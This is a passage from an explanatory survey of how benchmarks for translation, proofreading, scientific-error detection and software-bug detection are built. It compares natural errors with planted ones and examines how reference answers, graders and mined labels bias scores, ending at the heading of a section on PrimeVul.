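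Velazquez and colleagues scored four commercial engines against the LangMark post-edits, along with the engine that had produced the drafts. The drafting engine came first in all seven languages. Its edit rate in Italian was 14.6%, compared with 25.3% for the next best. Some of this lead could be real, because the engine was tailored to Smartsheet's material and the others weren't. But post-edits of its own drafts would have favoured it even if all five engines had been equally good, and these scores can't show how much each cause contributed.

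Blind judgements by translators avoid the problem. Nunziatini and Speroni (2026), in *AI Post-Editing in Production*, used both methods to evaluate a system in which a language model revises a draft using the client's style guide and similar past translations. Both authors work at Welocalize, which sells the system. They first compared the output of five set-ups with human reference translations on 71,262 segments of client material in ten languages. Then 60 professional translators, who did not know which set-up had produced each translation, ranked the outputs for a sample of 6,618 segments, with ties allowed, and marked the errors.

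| Set-up | Edit distance from reference (lower is better) | BLEU, a word-overlap metric | Ranked first by translators | Share of all major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate draft, revised by AI | 0.12 | 66.7 | 57% | 13.7% |
| Usual production drafts, revised by AI | 0.11 | 70.0 | 47% | 21.7% |
| Google Translate | 0.21 | 42.1 | 44% | 20.1% |
| Language model translating directly | 0.20 | 46.6 | 41% | 19.7% |
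| DeepL | 0.22 | 41.3 | 38% | 25.0% |

The production set-up scored far better than Google Translate on the metrics, with about half the edit distance. The translators ranked it first only slightly more often, and found slightly more serious errors in it. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that 36% of its segments were exact matches from the translation memory, which the AI left unchanged. Many of these were probably identical to the reference, which would improve the scores without any work by the AI. Nunziatini and Speroni computed edit distance against human post-edits but don't say which drafts the translators had edited, so the references may also favour some set-ups over others.

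AI revision clearly improved Google's drafts by both methods. Translators preferred the revised version by 57% to 44%, a smaller margin than a reader would expect from the rise in BLEU from 42 to 67.

The production data also showed that the AI had trouble with "fuzzy matches", old translations of similar but not identical sentences, a weakness that a tidier test could have missed. Fuzzy matches made up about 19% of the production drafts but accounted for 33% of the severe errors, perhaps because the AI sometimes kept details that belonged to the older sentence.

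### Translations made for testing, and how annotators mark errors

The best-known translation benchmarks pair mostly natural source texts with references that translators wrote for the test. FLORES-200 has 1,012 test sentences in 204 languages. WMT, an annual machine translation conference, runs a contest with new texts each year from sources such as news, social media and literature. If the translators work from scratch instead of editing a machine's draft, their references don't favour the engine that produced the draft, but each is still only one of many good translations.

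Overlap with a reference is therefore a poor guide to quality when systems are good. Newer metrics are models trained to predict human ratings, but they can also be wrong. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the 2026 WMT contest, apparently about a racehorse that was "travelling beautifully". Google Translate's Czech version used a verb for going on a journey. A human annotator rated it 70 out of 100, the lowest of four translations, while one such metric rated it 86, the highest.

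It is more careful to have a person mark the errors directly. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator highlights the faulty words, chooses a category such as mistranslation, omission or grammar, and assigns a severity. The instructions in QE4PE define a major error as one that may confuse or mislead the reader or hinder use of the text, while a minor error has a limited effect. A "neutral" label covers acceptable wording that the annotator would have written differently. To turn the marks into a score, evaluators add up penalty points, commonly one for a minor error and five for a major one.

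On this scale, the penalty for translating "pitch" as tar would probably be five points. The Portuguese sentence without "abrindo" would lose no points, and "pannelli di controllo" would lose one point at most, unless the client regarded the wrong term as serious. This ranking makes more sense than the one based on edit rate, but it depends on the annotator judging each case well.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler method in which the annotator marks minor and major errors without categorising them, then rates the whole segment from 0 to 100. Sarti and colleagues combined MQM's error categories with this rating. One annotator gave 90 to an Italian segment in which an acronym should have been spelled out and 70 to another with a slight mistranslation. Both errors were minor, so a simple points system would have scored them the same.

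Annotation is expensive, and ratings from different rounds aren't directly comparable, so a fair test of a new system requires annotators to rate the older systems again. Language models are a cheaper alternative, but *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) found only moderate agreement between models and human annotators across three tasks, including marking errors in WMT translations.

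### Narrow scores on easy text

By 2025, WMT's organisers had concluded that their usual test material was too easy. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...".

In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Cohere compared the difficulty of the 2024 and 2026 tests by having annotators mark errors in the same system's output on both. The annotators found at least one major error in 15.8% of segments on the 2024 test and 24.0% on the 2026 test. These figures are only a rough guide to how much harder the test had become, because the two groups of annotators differed slightly and the error rate for Korean fell from 29.9% to 19.3%.

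An easy test can hide large differences between systems. On an expanded version of the 2024 test, a trained metric scored Google Translate at 80.8 and Cohere's new system at 80.6. On the 2026 test, a language model scored them at 68.2 and 83.6. Both the text and the grader changed, so harder material may explain only part of the new gap.

*HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 systems on the Chinese-to-English part of FLORES-200 and on a new set of specialist texts. The same language model rated every translation from 0 to 100. The systems scored between 87.3 and 95.1 on FLORES, a range of 7.9 points, compared with a range of 15.7 points on the specialist texts.

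The new set combines natural and constructed parts. Li and colleagues started with 108,554 existing pairs of Chinese and English texts. A language model scored the pairs for specialist knowledge, difficulty and reference quality, and the team used these scores to select 10,000 pairs from 12 fields, including law, medicine, finance and history. Selecting items by the judged difficulty of the text, rather than by whether the tested systems failed, should let through fewer bad references than the filter behind Humanity's Last Exam did. People checked 600 pairs and judged 95% of the references adequate.

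Most of the extra spread came from the weaker systems. The smallest Gemma model fell from 87.3 on FLORES to 75.7 on the specialist texts, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 94.9 to 91.4. The ten best scores spanned 1.3 points on FLORES and 1.8 on the specialist texts. Small models were therefore much further behind on the specialist texts than on FLORES, but the specialist texts barely helped to separate the leading models. Either the leading models are close in quality, or the grading model can't detect the differences between them.

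### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar and colleagues took the annotated approach much further by inviting people to write or find examples that leading translation systems get wrong. They collected 3,456 examples covering 109 languages. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", is feminine, but these nurses must be men because they hold a men's record. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word.

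A contributor enters the example and a correct translation. The platform then shows how up to ten systems translate it, and the contributor writes one or more rules that describe their failures. In the nurses example, the rule is that the translation must not use "sestra" or a similar word. A language model checks every translation against every rule. The platform accepts the example only if the contributor's translation passes and at most two of the systems pass. Another contributor then reviews the example for fairness.

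A translation has to satisfy every rule for its example, and a system's score is the percentage of examples it passes. The rules make grading easier because the grading model no longer has to find the problem itself. When Zouhar and colleagues used six different models as graders, the models ranked the systems more consistently when they had the rules. Without rules, all six rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations above the human ones.

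The results separate leading systems that look almost equal on FLORES. On 911 text examples chosen mainly for difficulty, with Gemma 4 as the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 44%, GPT-5.6 Sol on 34%, GPT-5.6 Luna on 21% and Google Translate on 3%. The human translations passed on 99%, as expected, since the platform had required them to pass.

In one experiment, showing models the rules before they translated raised their average pass rate from 7% to 90%. Although some rules practically give away the answer, the size of the increase suggests that the models can usually express the right meaning but, without the rules, fail to detect that the obvious translation is wrong.

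Most of the translations may still be useful despite the low pass rates. Zouhar and colleagues asked 22 bilingual annotators to rate translations of 317 examples, first without the rules and then with them. With the rules, the average rating rose from 81 to 91 for the human translations and fell from 77 to 68 for Gemini's. The rules may have helped the annotators notice real errors that they had missed, or led them to penalise things they had considered unimportant. In either case, the 44% pass rate measures performance on chosen traps, and Zouhar and colleagues say that they don't intend it as an estimate of ordinary translation quality.

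The benchmark's noise ceiling is also unknown. The difficulty filter favours examples with unfair rules, just as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam favoured wrong answers. Requiring the human translation to pass offers limited protection, because the same person writes both the translation and the rules. The only other safeguard is a single reviewer. Nobody has published an audit of a random sample.

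Zouhar and colleagues plan to keep adding examples and to update the systems that contributors try to defeat. This should delay saturation, but each release will then contain examples chosen to defeat newer systems. A model could improve and still score lower on the next release, so measuring progress will require running old and new models on the same release.

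## Proofreading and scientific papers: genuine errors and planted ones

Natural errors are harder to collect for proofreading than for translation, because the public normally sees only the corrected text. To get natural errors from published writing, a benchmark maker has to find the ones that editors missed.

### Searching published text for errors

Before building a benchmark for correcting Chinese professional writing, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, ran three commercial proofreading products on 4 million characters of text. Half came from professional sources, mainly government websites, and half from users of online forums. The team set aside suggestions about punctuation and formatting, which are often matters of convention, and annotators checked the remaining suggestions, more than 16,000, by hand. A suggestion counted as confirmed only if the text was wrong and the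 suggested fix was right.

Averaged over the three products, the professional text had 4.06 confirmed errors per 10,000 characters and the forum posts had 13.62. At the professional rate, collecting 1,000 errors would take about 2.5 million characters of text. Kai and colleagues concluded that errors in professional text were too sparse. The forum posts had more errors, but they were informal and lacked authoritative sources to check them against.

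The true error rate is probably higher than 4.06, because the products miss some errors. On the benchmark Kai and colleagues later built, the same three products caught 47% to 69% of wrong words but only 3% to 11% of factual errors.

The mix of natural errors was a stronger reason to give up on them than their scarcity. Most were wrong words, and the few factual errors were mostly ones a program can look up in a list, such as names and units. A benchmark built from them would mainly test models on what the products could already do. Scarcity also can't be the whole reason. At 4.06 per 10,000 characters, the 2 million characters of professional text had already given the team about 800 confirmed errors per product, and the finished benchmark has only about 2,100.

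The team therefore started with clean professional paragraphs on current affairs, finance, law and medicine, and planted errors in them. A language model inserted wrong words, bad punctuation and factual mistakes such as an outdated regulation. People checked the results and wrote the grammatical errors themselves, because the model's were hard to control. The team also kept some flaws already in the sources, such as characters misread from scanned documents.

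To test how realistic the benchmark's planted errors were, two annotators judged 200 of them alongside 200 real errors, without being told which were which. Both annotators judged 71.5% of the planted errors to be natural, while one judged 79.5% of the real errors to be natural and the other 89.5%. This suggests the planted errors are fairly convincing individually. But the samples contained equal numbers of each error type, so the comparison can't show whether the benchmark contains the different types in realistic proportions.

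The best model, GLM-4.7, got an F1 score of 65.8% for correcting errors when it could search for evidence, while the commercial products got 22% to 29%. Search helped most with factual errors, raising GLM-4.7's score from 29.8% to 62.7%. The grader accepts only corrections that match the single reference in location and wording, so it rejects some valid ones.

### Planted errors make precision look better

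The benchmark has about 49 errors per 10,000 characters, twelve times the rate that the products found in published professional text. This affects precision, the share of a model's edits that are correct, because a model makes unnecessary edits even when nothing is wrong. An agent based on the model DeepSeek-V3.2 made about 39 edits per 10,000 characters in paragraphs with no listed errors. Across the benchmark, it corrected about 70% of the errors. If d is the number of errors per 10,000 characters, its precision should be roughly

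0.7d / (0.7d + 39).

With 49 errors per 10,000 characters, this gives a precision of 47%, close to the 53% that Kai and colleagues measured. With 4.06 errors, it gives 7%, or about fourteen unnecessary edits for every useful one. Some of the 39 edits may have been reasonable, and the real error rate may be well above 4.06. But even with 12 errors, precision would be only 18%. An editor deciding whether to run this agent on nearly finished text would learn little from its precision on the benchmark.

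### What drafts and published corrections offer

Kai and colleagues point out that their search shows errors are sparse in professional text after editing. Drafts contain many more, and some organisations keep both the draft and the edited version.

*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) uses 135,389 documents from Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. The documents cover over 40 academic fields. Each record contains the text that a non-native speaker submitted for paid editing between 2018 and 2025 and the version that a professional editor returned. In a sample of 6,000 documents, the median document had 196 edits.

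Park and colleagues studied whether programs that detect AI writing react to polished English, so they didn't need to know which edits fixed errors. A proofreading benchmark would require that information. The documents average roughly one edit for every five words, and the company's 25-page guidelines tell editors to improve clarity, naturalness and word choice as well as grammar. Each record contains only the original and edited versions, with no reasons for the changes, so a model could lose points just for following a different house style.

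Privacy is another drawback. Clients send the company unpublished manuscripts, which may contain results nobody else has seen. The company could test models on them internally, but outsiders couldn't recheck the reference answers. Researchers found the faults in FOLIO and Humanity's Last Exam by doing that kind of rechecking.

Drafts also change over time. For most of the detectors that Park and colleagues tested, professional editing changed the scores much less from 2023 onwards than before. This may be because many authors now polish their drafts with AI before paying for an editor. If so, recent records would poorly represent the mistakes people make without AI, though they might still represent the drafts editors now receive.

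Comparing several editors' revisions of the same text can show how much of their work is personal preference. In *Towards Automated Document Revision*, Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2024) had three professional editors independently revise the abstracts and introductions of the same 64 published papers. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the editors averaged 0.32 on what to change and 0.83 on how to change it. Only 19% of their edits fixed grammar or spelling. Editors would probably agree more on rough drafts, which have more obvious mistakes. But these results suggest that a second editor would have left unchanged many of the "faulty" sentences in the copy-edited articles that Daudaravicius and colleagues collected.

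Newspaper corrections are much less ambiguous, since the newspaper states both what it printed and what it should have printed. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, studied 234 correction notices from Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper. One article had "2 tons" instead of "20,000 tons", another gave a price per barrel instead of per gallon, and a third spelled a manager's surname with the wrong characters for the same sound. These three kinds of error account for 49 of the corrections. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such error among 620 false answers from two benchmarks of AI mistakes. Planting the mistakes that language models tend to make would therefore miss some that journalists make.

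The team then wrote programs to plant seven of the newspaper's error types in other Nikkei articles. GPT-5.4, working without search, identified the wrong words in these articles with an F1 of 52.0%, but only 16.9% on 147 real errors from the correction notices.

Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the real errors require more background knowledge. Some may be impossible to detect without looking something up, as when an article gave a company's capital as 30 million yen instead of 35 million, so even a perfect proofreader without search might score well below 100%. Some planted errors were also unusually easy. Annotators judged that 75 of them were noticeable from bad grammar or the inserted word alone.

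The newspaper's own staff had already missed every one of the real errors, so these are probably harder to catch than the typical error in a reporter's draft. That makes them a suitable test for a tool that checks articles just before publication, but the 16.9% may understate how well a tool would do on first drafts.

Correction notices from public institutions avoid the privacy problem. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, extracted 5,673 corrections to individual language versions of EU laws. For example, the French version of one directive required people to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. The drawback is contamination, which here could lower scores instead of raising them, because a model that has learned the wrong version may miss the error. Of the 2,082 errors that Gracia could test, 1,989 were still uncorrected in a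 public dataset for training legal models.

When Gracia showed five models both versions of a passage, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, about as often as guessing would. When the date and the word "corrigendum" were attached, the four larger models were almost always right. It isn't clear that training data caused the wrong choices, since a model trained on the legal dataset chose the errors no more often than the model it was based on.

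### Learner essays and a timer

Research on grammar correction has mostly relied on a different kind of test, in which the errors are natural and annotators wrote the reference corrections specifically for the test. Two standard sets, CoNLL-2014 (1,312 sentences) and BEA-2019 (4,477 sentences), consist mainly of essays by people learning English. The usual metric is F0.5, which combines precision and recall but gives more weight to precision.

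Vadehra, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Time Is Effort*, timed eight professional editors from the company Scribendi as they corrected these sentences. Each of the 5,789 sentences came in three versions, the original and one from each of two correction tools, GECToR and GEC-PD, for a total of 17,367. A different editor corrected each version of a sentence. The editors had instructions to change as little as possible and avoid rewriting.

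The team scored the results against the official references, along with GRECO, the best tool at the time:

| Corrected by | BEA-2019, F0.5 | CoNLL-2014, F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GECToR alone | 64.9 | 59.3 |
| Professional editor, starting from the original | 48.3 | 51.0 |
| Professional editor, starting from GECToR's output | 51.6 | 52.3 |
| GRECO alone | 80.5 | 70.5 |

By this measure, the professionals scored lower than both tools, and on BEA-2019 their corrections to GECToR's output lowered its score by 13 points. They fixed more of the listed errors, raising recall from 58% to 71%, but they also made many changes that weren't in the references, so precision fell from 67% to 48%.

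An earlier project had ten annotators correct CoNLL-2014. The two who had produced the official references scored 98.6, as expected, and the other eight scored between 47 and 56. A competent person who doesn't share the official annotators' habits therefore scores about 50. Tools can score higher by learning those habits, so a rise from 60 to 80 may reflect closer imitation of the annotators as much as better English. The metric is a poor guide to progress once tools have passed the other eight annotators' scores.

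Editing time doesn't depend on the references. Editors needed 31.2 seconds on average for an original sentence, 26.8 seconds after GECToR and 27.5 seconds after GEC-PD, so the tools saved about 4 seconds, or 12% to 14%. Rewriting a phrase added the most time, followed by changing punctuation. An editing company would probably find the time saved more useful than an F0.5 score. However, the measurements come from isolated sentences in a survey form, and both tools are now very old. Current models might save much more time, or they might slow editors down by rewriting sentences that were fine.

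### Errors in scientific papers: FLAWS and SPOT

Mistakes in proofs and experiments are much harder to find than misspelled words, and harder to collect. Two benchmarks from 2025 took opposite approaches to this problem.

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, planted errors in papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference. A language model listed each paper's main claims and, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages to introduce a conceptual error that undermined it. A fresh copy of the same model tried to find the error in the altered paper, and the team discarded any error that this copy found or judged too easy. This filter kept 7% of the 9,154 errors written by GPT 5 and 39% of the 4,025 written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. After discarding papers that no longer compiled and keeping one error per paper from each model, the team had 713 pairs of papers and errors.

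This kind of filter can favour faulty items, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam, but it seems to have done little harm here. Graduate-level researchers checked 58 of the planted errors and judged 57 valid.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of genuine errors in scientific papers. The team started with withdrawn papers from the preprint server arXiv and criticisms from PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published papers. GPT-4o reduced these to 27,233 reports that pointed to a specific place in a paper. The team then dropped reports that required outside evidence, such as another paper's images, and kept only recent papers, which left 273. They kept only errors that the original authors had acknowledged, then checked each case by hand, and ended with 91 errors in 83 papers. Of these errors, 59 had led to a published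 correction and 32 to a retraction.

SPOT's errors are real, but their proportions aren't entirely natural. Duplicated images dominated the collection at first, so the team removed some of them. The final set has 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated figures, 18 inconsistencies in data, and a few errors of other kinds.

| | FLAWS | SPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Material | machine learning papers from one conference | papers from ten scientific fields |
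| Errors | 713, planted by two language models | 91, acknowledged by the authors |
| Filter | drops errors that the planting model can find | drops errors that authors haven't acknowledged or that need outside evidence |
| What counts as a find | any of up to ten excerpts matches an affected passage | the location matches and a model confirms that the error is the same |
| Other passages flagged | no penalty | count as false alarms |
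| Best result in 2025 | GPT 5 found 39.1% | o3 found 21.1%, with 6.1% precision |

FLAWS's grader is accurate. On 253 cases where human annotators agreed with each other, it accepted 6 of 190 failures and rejected 1 of 63 successes. Correcting for these errors with Rogan and Gladen's method lowers GPT 5's score only slightly, from 39.1% to about 38%.

The number of attempts matters far more. GPT 5's first choice was right only 9.0% of the time, and its first three included the error 19.2% of the time. It usually offered eight or nine excerpts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro offered about four. Counting all ten attempts therefore favors models that guess more.

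GPT 5 also found 31% of the errors it had planted, although another copy of GPT 5 had missed all of them during filtering. The filter worked from the paper's source code and used a stricter matching rule, which may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably chance variation between runs. Results also vary between runs on SPOT, where o3's success rate rose from 18% with one attempt to 38% with four.

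o3's precision of 6.1% on SPOT needs careful interpretation. Its recall of 21.1% is about 19 of the 91 listed errors, which implies that it flagged around 315 passages, or nearly four per paper. Most papers have only one listed error. Even if o3 had found all 91 errors with this many flags, its precision would have been only 29%.

After examining some cases with experts, Son and colleagues assume that the other flags were all wrong, in which case the low ceiling wouldn't matter. Xi and colleagues are more doubtful, pointing out that many arXiv papers have never been peer reviewed and may contain errors beyond the one that led to withdrawal. Nobody has checked all of o3's flags, so the true precision is unknown.

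### Newer results on SPOT

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores. The tool, PAT, divides a paper into segments, uses more computing on the difficult ones and combines the reviews. On 29 equation and proof errors from SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% in a single call, and PAT, using the same model, found 89.7%.

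Jayaram and colleagues list these figures beside the original 21.1%, but warn that they aren't directly comparable. Their grader accepts any description logically equivalent to the listed error, and a team member checked its decisions. The subset also leaves out duplicated figures, which o3 never found in four attempts. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6% within four attempts under the stricter grader. The rise from 21.1% to 55.2% therefore overstates the improvement in models, perhaps by a lot.

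The comparison between PAT and a single call is more reliable because it uses the same model, papers and grader. PAT found 26 of the 29 errors and the single call found 16. With so few errors, the exact size of PAT's advantage is uncertain, and there is no figure for how many false alarms each produced.

Survey responses from authors give some idea of how useful PAT is outside the benchmark. Google offered it to people preparing submissions to two conferences. Of the 733 ICML authors who responded, 35% reported that it had found a significant theoretical problem that took over an hour to fix, as did 12% of the 124 respondents at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. But only 65% of the ICML respondents and 56% of the STOC respondents described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. The respondents may not be typical, and their papers were still drafts. Even so, the survey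 suggests that papers often contain serious errors that no one has listed, which is a problem for any grader that treats every unlisted flag as false.

### Why the two scores can't be subtracted

GPT 5 scored 39.1% on FLAWS, 18 points above o3's 21.1% on SPOT. The models, subjects, error types and scoring rules all differ, and any of these could produce a gap of this size, so the gap doesn't show how much easier planted errors are than real ones. SPOT's 27 duplicated figures alone were enough to lower o3's recall, and FLAWS has no comparable category.

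The tests also differ in whether they exclude easy or difficult errors. FLAWS discards planted errors that a model can find, so the remaining ones are harder to find. SPOT includes only errors that somebody noticed and located precisely, and that the paper's authors admitted. This probably excludes disputed errors and subtle ones that no reader has caught.

The Nikkei study is a better comparison because it used the same model, newspaper and metric for both kinds of error. Its gap of 35 points suggests that planted errors can be far easier than real ones. But in *DataTrace*, which tests tracing data errors to their causes, the strongest model did better on real faults than on planted ones. Which kind is easier seems to depend on how the makers choose each set. Nikkei's real errors had escaped professional editors, while nobody had filtered its planted errors for difficulty.

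A proper comparison would run the same models on real and planted errors of the same types, in scientific papers from the same fields, with the same limit on how many possible errors a model can flag. It would also need to record how each real error was found, since readers find some kinds of error more easily than others.

### Revisions with instructions added

Another limitation of real corrections is that they show what an author changed but not what else should have changed. If the number of documents in a dataset falls from 215 to 80, for example, a later sentence that calls the dataset "medium-scale" may need correcting too. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests whether models make these further corrections. It uses artificial papers because the test-maker has to know every sentence that depends on the altered fact. The best model updated 70.5% of the sentences that referred to the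 fact indirectly. To check whether the problem arises in real papers, Kruthof had a language model search 199 of them, and it found descriptions that depend on a number in 37%.

*EdiTikZ* (Greisinger, Zhao and Eger, 2026) uses existing figures and generates only the missing editing instructions. The figures are written in TikZ, a programming language for drawing diagrams in scientific documents. Successive versions of a paper often contain successive versions of a figure, but the author rarely writes down what to change. The team collected 391,000 pairs of similar figures from arXiv, the code-hosting site GitHub and a help forum. A vision-language model then compared the images and code in each pair and wrote instructions for turning one figure into the other.

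These figure revisions are plausible, but not all of them actually happened. The team couldn't reliably trace each figure's history, so some pairs may be two related figures from the same paper. Each pair also produces two tasks, one in each direction, and at most one of them matches a change the author made.

Two annotators checked 125 pairs and found at least one error in half of the model's instructions, usually an omission or a misread detail. When the model had no access to the figures' code, it made errors in 80% of the instructions. So for the benchmark itself, the team took 345 pairs from papers published between March and June 2026, and six annotators corrected all 690 instructions by hand. This was far less work than inventing 690 figures and revisions, and it removed errors that could have led to a model being penalised for doing what the author did.

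The corrected instructions probably describe the difference between two figures more precisely than a researcher would when asking for help. The test therefore measures whether a model can carry out a detailed request, but not whether it can judge what would improve a figure.

The team's own 9-billion-parameter model had the highest automatic score, 0.726 out of 1, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.693 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.673. It had trained on hundreds of thousands of instructions from the same model that drafted the benchmark's instructions, so the familiar style may have given it an advantage, much as post-edits favour the translation engine that wrote the draft. Nine people who rated the edited figures put it above GPT-5.6 Sol but level with Gemini.

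## Software bugs: real faults, planted faults and labels taken from fixes

Researchers in software testing compared planted bugs with real ones years before anyone planted errors in papers to test language models. They want to know how many bugs a test suite would catch, but nobody has a full list of the bugs in a real program. So they often plant bugs and count how many the suite catches.

The usual method of planting faults is *mutation*. A tool makes one small change to working code, such as swapping an operator, altering a constant or deleting a statement. Each altered copy is a mutant, and a test suite detects the mutant if at least one test fails on it. The suite's mutation score is the percentage of mutants it detects.

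A function might return the larger of two numbers by checking whether a > b. If the tool changes this to a < b, the function returns the smaller number, and a test with the numbers 1 and 2 will fail. If the tool changes it to a ≥ b, the function still gives the right answer for every input, so no test can detect the mutant.

### Defects4J and the link between mutants and real bugs

Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults, while faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. But Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) point out in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* that only one of the eight programs in that study contained real faults. They collected a much larger set of real bugs, which became the database Defects4J. Just, Jalali and Ernst (2014) write in *Defects4J* that researchers had rarely used real bugs because they are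 hard to extract and reproduce.

The team searched the histories of five open-source Java programs for changes that developers had marked as bug fixes, and found 1,179 candidates. For 836 of these, the team could compile the code from before and after the fix. In 437 of those cases, a test failed on the old version because of the bug and passed on the new one. The team then read each fix and separated it from unrelated changes, such as new features. They discarded the cases where they couldn't do this, which left 357 bugs.

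The bugs, fixes and tests in Defects4J are therefore natural, but the faulty programs are partly artificial. To isolate each bug, the team put it back into the repaired program, so the exact faulty version may never have existed. Only 30% of the candidate bugs were kept, and a bug could not be included unless a developer had written a test for it.

Just and colleagues then measured the link between mutants and real bugs. For each bug, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes the bug. If the added test also helped the suite detect more mutants, they called the bug "coupled" to mutants. They found that 73% of the bugs were coupled.

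Some of this coupling may come from *coverage*, the amount of code that the tests run. A test that runs new code will usually detect some mutants there, whatever bug it was written for. The mutation score rose in 94% of cases when the added test increased coverage, and in 59% when it didn't.

The team also used automatic tools to generate 35,141 test suites. For each bug, they compared the mutation scores of the suites that caught it with those of the suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that caught the bug had significantly higher scores for 182 of 194 bugs. The comparison needs suites of both kinds, so it leaves out the 159 of the 357 bugs that no generated suite caught. These are presumably among the hardest to detect.

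For 95 bugs, the test that exposed the bug detected no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of these, such as a call that searches for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They found no suitable kind of mutation for the other 63. In 37 of those, the developers had to change or rewrite the algorithm. Others involved code that should not have been there, or arithmetic that fails only for certain values. One program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. This fails when the product is too large to store and wraps around to zero, as 65,536 × 65,536 does in 32-bit arithmetic.

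These results support using mutants to compare test suites, except on bugs that come from a wrong algorithm. They give weaker support for using mutants to test AI reviewers, because a test suite runs the code, while a reviewer may only read it, and a swapped operator can look out of place in otherwise correct code. In *RTLReviewBench*, for example, AI reviewers missed planted bugs only about a third as often as bugs that language models had made.

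### How a fix becomes a label

Researchers who build detectors for security flaws need thousands of examples, far more than they could isolate by hand as the Defects4J team did. They usually mine the labels from public records:

1. Find a reported flaw in a public database, such as the US National Vulnerability Database.
2. Follow its link to the commit that fixed it. A commit is a set of changes that a developer saves together.
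3. Take the code as it was before the commit, and label every function that the commit changed as vulnerable.
4. Label the repaired versions, and the functions that the commit left alone, as not vulnerable.

The third step causes most of the trouble, because developers often make other changes in the same commit. Suppose a program reads images one row at a time without checking that each row fits in memory. A developer fixes this and tidies up nearby code:

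| Function | What the commit changes | Mined label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_row` | adds the missing size check | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| `print_row` | renames a variable from `n` to `num_bytes` | vulnerable | not vulnerable |
| `log_error`, a helper | adds a message for rejected rows | vulnerable | not vulnerable |

Two of the three "vulnerable" labels are wrong. The dataset also gets a second copy of `print_row`, labelled not vulnerable, which differs from the first only in a variable's name. A detector trained on this pair could learn to treat the name `n` as evidence of a vulnerability.

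*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a case from the compression library zstd. The commit that fixed a reported flaw changed four functions, and the dataset Big-Vul labels all four as vulnerable. The commit added a missing check to one of them and only debugging messages to the other three.

The fixes in a mined dataset come from developers' ordinary work, but the dataset's creators have to add the function labels. A developer recorded that a commit fixed a flaw but didn't record which of the changed functions had contained it.

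### How accurate the labels are

Big-Vul takes its labels from a vulnerability database in the way described above. Devign searched the histories of two large projects for commits with security-related keywords, then had people remove the commits that weren't security fixes. Researchers often describe Devign as manually labelled because of this check, but people checked only the commits, and every function changed in an accepted commit was labelled automatically.

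In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 randomly chosen functions labelled vulnerable from each dataset they studied. Two of them read each function and its fix independently, then discussed their disagreements. They judged 80% of the labels correct in Devign and 54% in Big-Vul. The 26-point difference is too large to be sampling error alone.

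Two later audits were less favourable to Devign. Risse, Liu and Böhme spent over 150 hours checking 100 functions from each of three datasets for *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024). Ding, Fu and colleagues had three people check 50 functions from Devign for *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024). That paper takes its figure for Big-Vul from *DiverseVul* (2023), which based it on an even smaller sample.

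| Audit | What counts as a correct label | Big-Vul | Devign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | the changed lines are relevant to the reported flaw | 54% | 80% |
| Risse and colleagues | the function was the source of the flaw | 39% | 47% |
| Ding and colleagues | the function itself contains a flaw | 25% | 24% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from these definitions. Croft and colleagues accepted the label in ambiguous cases, such as a function that calls the vulnerable one. Risse and colleagues counted these labels as wrong, because repairing the vulnerable function would make its caller safe too. Under the two stricter standards, Devign's manual check gives it no clear advantage over Big-Vul.

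The audits also found different kinds of error. In Risse and colleagues' sample, 54% of Devign's wrong labels came from commits that hadn't fixed a security flaw, which is the error its manual check was meant to prevent. In Big-Vul, 79% of the wrong labels came from security fixes that also changed other functions.

Artificial code avoids these errors. Croft and colleagues found no wrong labels among 70 functions from Juliet, a set of programs generated to contain known flaws. But 84% of Juliet's 253,000 functions were copies or near-copies of others, so the set has much less variety than its size implies.

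### Wrong labels can raise a score

Wrong reference answers in FOLIO and Humanity's Last Exam mostly lowered models' scores. Wrong labels in mined security datasets can instead raise detectors' scores, because the detectors train on labels with the same kinds of error as the test labels.

Croft and colleagues showed this by running trained detectors on the functions they had checked by hand. All of these functions were labelled "vulnerable", so every one a detector flagged counted as correct under the original labels. With the corrected labels, precision was 71% on Devign and 50% on Big-Vul. Both figures are slightly lower than the share of correct labels in the sample, so the detectors flagged wrongly labelled functions at least as readily as truly vulnerable ones. They had apparently learned to recognise functions that security commits tend to change.

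### PrimeVul and the fall from 68 to 3

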